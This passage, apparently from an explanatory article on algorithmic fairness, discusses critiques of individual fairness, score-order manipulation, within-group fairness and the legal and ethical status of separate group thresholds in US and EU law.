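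A college that refuses every applicant satisfies individual fairness because it treats everyone the same, but capable applicants could still complain that it denied them a chance for no good reason. Fleisher concludes from this case that similar treatment is at most necessary for fairness and cannot define it.

Fleisher also argues that nobody can choose the distance without first deciding what is fair. Imagine two universities that use race in admissions. One has learned from its past decisions to prefer white applicants, who do better there partly because the university and the job market are racist. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each could choose a distance under which its rule treats similar people similarly, and the condition gives no reason to prefer one distance to the other.

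Some researchers hope to learn the distance measure from people's judgements about who is similar. Fleisher objects that averaging many judgements removes random errors but not shared prejudices. Group statistics could reveal such a prejudice, so Fleisher recommends using them alongside individual fairness.

Räz shows that individual fairness does not protect the order of scores either. Someone who wants to move a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one can "fold" the scores:

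- scores below 0.5 stay as they are;
- scores between 0.5 and 0.6 run in reverse, so 0.5 stays at 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 0.4;
- scores above 0.6 fall by 0.2.

The applicant who had 0.6 is now behind the one who had 0.5. They are still 0.1 apart, and no other two people have moved further apart, so the new scores meet the condition if the old ones did. A separate requirement to preserve the applicants' order would catch this reversal. The choice of distance can also let every possible rule pass. This happens if any two people with different records are placed at a distance of 1 and no two records are identical.

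In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue that an individual fairness criterion should compare people, that a finite piece of evidence should be enough to prove any violation, and that the criterion should have a direction, for instance by ranking some decisions as better than others. Within-group fairness fits this description well. One accepted applicant and one refused applicant with a higher score are enough to prove a violation, and the refused applicant is clearly the one with the complaint. Two people are also enough to prove a violation of the distance condition, but its formula is the same if they swap places, so it does not identify who was wronged. Ben-David and colleagues hope that evidence of harm to particular people could help those people challenge decisions, including in court. To prove cherry-picking, a claimant would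 still need reliable scores for both applicants.

### The law on separate thresholds

Separate thresholds preserve the order within each group, but they openly use group membership, which anti-discrimination law often forbids. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using "different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to end race-norming, the practice of reporting an applicant's test result as a percentile within their racial group. Race-norming kept each group's members in score order, so the ban covers the kind of remedy that Favier and Calders recommend.

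The same Act confirmed that an employer can be liable for disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a group, even unintentionally, without sufficient business justification. Employers therefore had a legal reason to narrow gaps between groups but could not do so with separate cut-offs. The federal government reduced this pressure in 2025. An executive order in April told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in December the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive its funding. Workers can still sue under the 1991 Act. Employers under less pressure to equalise their figures have less reason to cherry-pick, but also less reason to correct a real bias.

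European Union law allows "positive action" to compensate for disadvantage, within limits set by the Court of Justice. In *Marschall* (1997), the court accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men if the employer considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one of the other sex. An employer with a lower cut-off for women would probably face the same objection whenever it turned down a man who had scored higher than a woman it hired, unless it could show that the scores underrated women.

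The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring as high-risk, and requires their developers to look for bias in the data and reduce it. Developers may process data on ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions, but the Act does not authorise separate thresholds for different groups. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

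One ethical objection to separate thresholds is that a score should have the same consequences for everyone. If judges treated a given COMPAS score more severely for white defendants than for black ones, the white defendants could object that they were being treated worse because of their race. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, answers with an example about hiring. Because of past discrimination, only 20 of 500 female applicants are qualified for a job, compared with 180 of 500 male applicants. A committee correctly judges 90 per cent of qualified people and 90 per cent of unqualified people, whatever their sex. It considers 194 men qualified, of whom 162 are, and 66 women, of whom only 18 are. The same verdict therefore indicates a different chance of being qualified for each sex, yet few people would call the committee biased against men.

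Lippert-Rasmussen sees no good reason to judge sentencing differently, so is open in principle to reading risk scores differently by race to equalise error rates. This ethical argument does not show that a court would allow it. The hiring example also shows the danger of demanding equal precision. Precision for women is 0.27, which is below the men's base rate of 0.36, so the committee would have to cherry-pick among the men to match it.

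A developer who cannot set separate thresholds for each group but still wants to narrow a gap between them may turn to methods that use group membership only in training. Experiments by Lipton and colleagues showed that such methods can reward traits typical of a group and pass over members who lack them. A ban on separate thresholds, which preserve the ranking within each group, can therefore push developers toward methods that disrupt it. Courts might also treat the deliberate use of such traits as discrimination, but a claimant would find this harder to prove than the use of two published cut-offs.

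Merging scores, as Okati and colleagues do, avoids separate cut-offs because everyone with the same original score gets the same new one. But the method does not aim to narrow the gap between groups, and it uses group data to decide which scores to merge. The 1991 Act also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results" of a test on the basis of race or sex, so an American employer could not be sure even this method was lawful.
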